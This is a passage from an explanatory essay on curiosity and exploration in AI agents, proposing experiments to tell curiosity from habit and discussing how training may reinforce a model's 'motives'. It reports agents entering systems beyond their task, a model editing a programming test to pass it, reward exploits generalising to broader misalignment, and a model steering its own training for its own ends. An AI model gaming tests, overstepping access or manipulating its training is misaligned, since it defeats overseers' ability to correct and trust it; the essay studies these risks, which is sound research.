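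This explanation doesn't involve curiosity. The task was to break into systems, and an agent that pursues such a task too single-mindedly has a reason to enter any system that might help. The incidents are more like the robot knocking over a vase that is in its way. An agent could be both reckless and curious, but recklessness is enough to explain the incidents, and a remedy aimed at curiosity would probably miss the cause.

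### Evidence that would show curiosity

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a fault in one folder of a program, and the agent also opens a neighbouring folder of old notes. The agent may have been looking for something useful, or training may have given it a habit of opening everything. A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, might well describe either as exploration. Developers could tell these explanations apart by varying the folder's contents and the information the agent already has about it.

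| The notes are | Instrumental curiosity | Terminal curiosity | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and possibly useful | Opens them | Opens them | Opens them |
| New, but clearly useless for the task | Leaves them | Opens them | Opens them |
| Useless and already familiar | Leaves them | Leaves them | Opens them |

The middle row matters most, but it is easy to get wrong because the agent has to believe that the notes are useless, and telling it so may not convince it. The developers would also need many runs, since a language model picks its words partly at random and may open a folder once for no reason. Deducting a little task reward for each file opened would also help, because an agent that gives up reward to read useless notes provides stronger evidence than one that loses nothing by reading them. If the file holds random characters, an agent that seeks learning should lose interest quickly,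 while one drawn to surprise might keep reading.

Even a clear result would not show what caused the behaviour. Retraining without any curiosity bonus, as with the chipped block, would show whether the bonus was the cause. But the task reward alone could also produce a drive to look around. If models that inspect more succeed more, as in the game-engine tasks, training for success also reinforces inspection, and a model might keep inspecting where it no longer helps.

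The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, because an agent that writes "I wondered what was in here" may be repeating the way people explain such acts. Developers can learn more from what the agent does when the notes change from new to familiar.

### Exploring motives as well as actions

Some AI safety researchers argue that a model in training explores motives as well as actions. They use "motive" to mean a broad internal feature that affects the model's behavior across many situations, and they make no claim about feelings. In their view, the reward depends only on what the model does, and many different motives can lead to the same act. Training reinforces whichever motive was active when the act earned a reward. Motives that produce the same behavior in training may lead to very different acts elsewhere.

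For example, a model may find that it can pass a programming test by editing the test. In one attempt it may reason that the test is broken and the edit repairs it, and in another that the edit is an exploit. Both attempts earn full reward, but the second may teach the model to look for exploits in general. Developers might therefore influence what a model learns by shaping the reasons it explores for its actions, without blocking any action that earns reward. A model that understood its situation could do the same for its own ends by controlling what it explores during training.

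Some experiments fit this argument. Researchers at Anthropic found that models which learned to exploit flawed rewards during training also behaved worse on unrelated tests. Instructions that changed how the models interpreted the exploit reduced this effect, even when the models behaved the same way in training. In other experiments, training a model on harmful examples made it broadly misaligned, but most of the effect disappeared when the examples were presented as educational.

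None of these experiments isolates the effect of exploring motives. Changing the instructions also changes what the model associates with the act, which alone might explain the results. It is unclear whether such methods change what drives a model or only what it writes about itself, and long training might undo their effects. The argument is plausible, and the evidence so far is suggestive.

A bonus like *CDE*'s covers everything the model writes on the way to its answer, so up to the cap it rewards unusual reasons as well as unusual methods, whether the answer is right or wrong. Dai and colleagues measured accuracy, variety and confidence on mathematics problems, where motives hardly matter. In an agent that acts on real computer systems, a bonus for unusual reasoning could favour motives that its designers would not have chosen. Researchers could test this by training the same agent with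 and without the bonus and comparing how the two behave on tasks unlike those in training.
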